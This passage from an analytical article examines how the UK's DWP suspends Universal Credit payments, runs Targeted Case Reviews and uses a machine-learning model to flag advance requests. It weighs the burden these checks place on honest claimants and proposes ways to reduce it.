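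The change was also narrower than it sounded. Thirteen days after the hearing, the minister Paul Maynard wrote that DWP would not interrupt payments if claimants sent all the evidence on time, but that the Enhanced Review Team could still suspend payments if evidence was late or if there was "a high risk of fraud and/or error", according to the UK Parliament record. The second exception could cover many cases, because the team receives claims that DWP has already marked as high risk.

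It is hard to tell how much the change achieved because DWP lacks data. The Work Rights Centre alleged in April 2024 that unlawful suspensions were still affecting its clients, although many of its examples may date from before the change. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K said in Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* that suspensions could last for months even while a claimant was sending evidence.

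He also described a "catch-22" in which claimants can appeal if DWP ends their claim, but can only seek judicial review if it leaves the claim suspended. People whose cases DWP hasn't decided are therefore in a weaker legal position than people it has decided against.

### Targeted Case Reviews that find nothing

Universal Credit depends on things such as rent, savings, earnings and whether the claimant lives with a partner. In a Targeted Case Review, a claimant may have to find documents on several of these within two weeks.

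Agents found nothing wrong with about 739,000 claims in 2024-25, or 80% of those they reviewed. That is at least 20 times the number of high-risk advance requests that reviewers probably clear in a year. DWP said in its 2022-23 accounts that it intended to review 8 million claims by 2027-28, as Public Law Project notes. If the rate stayed at 80%, about 6.4 million of those reviews would find nothing wrong.

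DWP does not publish how much time claimants spend on a review. If each person with a correct claim spent two hours finding documents and answering questions, the total for 2024-25 would be about 1.5 million hours, or eight hours for every error agents found. Two hours would be only a nuisance for most people. But DWP has acknowledged that some claimants struggle with English, and that this can delay the return of a suspended benefit. A two-week deadline is also harder to meet for someone who is ill or has to ask a former landlord for papers.

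Reviews can also benefit claimants by finding that DWP has paid them too little. Peter Schofield, then the permanent secretary, told the committee in January 2024 that agents found an underpayment in "something like one in 10" of the claims they looked at, a rough figure he gave from memory of a visit to one team. Agents found errors in 24% of the reviews they completed in 2023-24. If that share includes underpayments and Schofield's figure is about right, roughly four in ten of the errors were underpayments. A review of an advance, however, can at best give the claimant the loan they asked for.

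The serious risk is that a review leads DWP to stop someone's payments. If agents apply the rule that Maynard described, a person with a correct claim could lose their income for sending evidence late. DWP would protect claimants better if it suspended payments only after staff had tried to phone them and checked the records it already holds.

If the machine-learning model that DWP is testing for these reviews finds errors more often, agents will review fewer correct claims for each error they find. But if it also selects some groups more often than others, those groups will do more of the unpaid work of proving their claims are right.

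### What claimants' accounts can show

Personal accounts are good evidence that a harm can happen and of how it happens, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a safeguard failed. DWP told MPs that claimants should always know what they needed to do during a suspension. The Child Poverty Action Group's client had nothing to act on for six weeks, because DWP had not yet asked her for anything. She sent her evidence quickly and DWP still did not restart her payments, a cause of harm that averages would not show.

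These accounts cannot show how often this happens. The 29 constituents had asked their MP for help, which people are more likely to do if their suspension is long or their neighbours have had the same problem. Charities also hear mainly from people in difficulty. If 29 people in one constituency had long suspensions, the national total could be a few hundred or many thousands. The published accounts also do not give the outcome of every case, so some of the 29 may not have been entitled.

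These biases can also work in the other direction, because people who struggle with English or fear the authorities may never contact an MP or a charity. Hardly anyone can describe the harm done by the Advances model, because claimants cleared by a reviewer receive the money a little late and do not learn that a model referred them. The lack of such accounts therefore only weakly supports DWP's view that the delay does little harm.

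DWP could measure the harm by interviewing a random sample of people whom reviewers had cleared, and asking whether they had borrowed money, missed a bill or gone without food while they waited. If 5% of a sample of 400 said yes, the true share would probably lie between about 3% and 7%. DWP could ask the same questions of people who received their advance the same day, to separate the effect of the check from the hardship that leads people to ask for an advance.

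### Whether checking everyone would be worse

DWP responds to complaints about the burden by saying that checking everyone before payment would burden more people. It checked everyone in person until the pandemic, so it is comparing the model with its own former policy.

For advances, the argument for using the model to choose whom to check is strong. The model refers at most about 4% of the requests it scores, so if DWP checked every request and each check took a day, at least 25 times as many honest people would have to wait. Randomly checking as many people as the model refers would spread the burden more evenly, but by DWP's measure it would find only about a third as much fraud.

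The argument does not justify the suspensions. DWP could have checked the same claims and kept paying people until it had a reason to stop, roughly the policy Couling described in 2024. It would have lost more money to fraudsters while staff worked through the backlog, possibly a considerable amount in 2020 and 2021, when organised groups were making false claims. A short suspension was therefore reasonable where there was clear evidence of a stolen identity. Leaving people without payment for 11 months, or for six weeks before anyone asked them a question, is much harder to defend.

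This argument also fits Targeted Case Review poorly. DWP's specialist team found errors more often in a random sample of claims than agents did in the claims they reviewed, though the team counts smaller errors than the agents do. These figures do not show that targeting spares honest people any checks, so random selection might lead to checks on no more of them for each error found.

DWP could also make checks less harmful without doing fewer of them. For an advance, it could pay £100 of the loan at once and hold back the rest until a reviewer had decided. The 2013 regulations set no minimum for such a payment. If all of the roughly 2,300 requests that reviewers refuse each year were fraudulent, DWP would lose about £230,000 a year, compared with a direct saving from the model of at most about £1.7 million. Fraudsters might make more requests to collect the £100, so DWP would need to limit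 each person to one such payment. But people who faced the longest waits or were wrongly refused would have something to live on.
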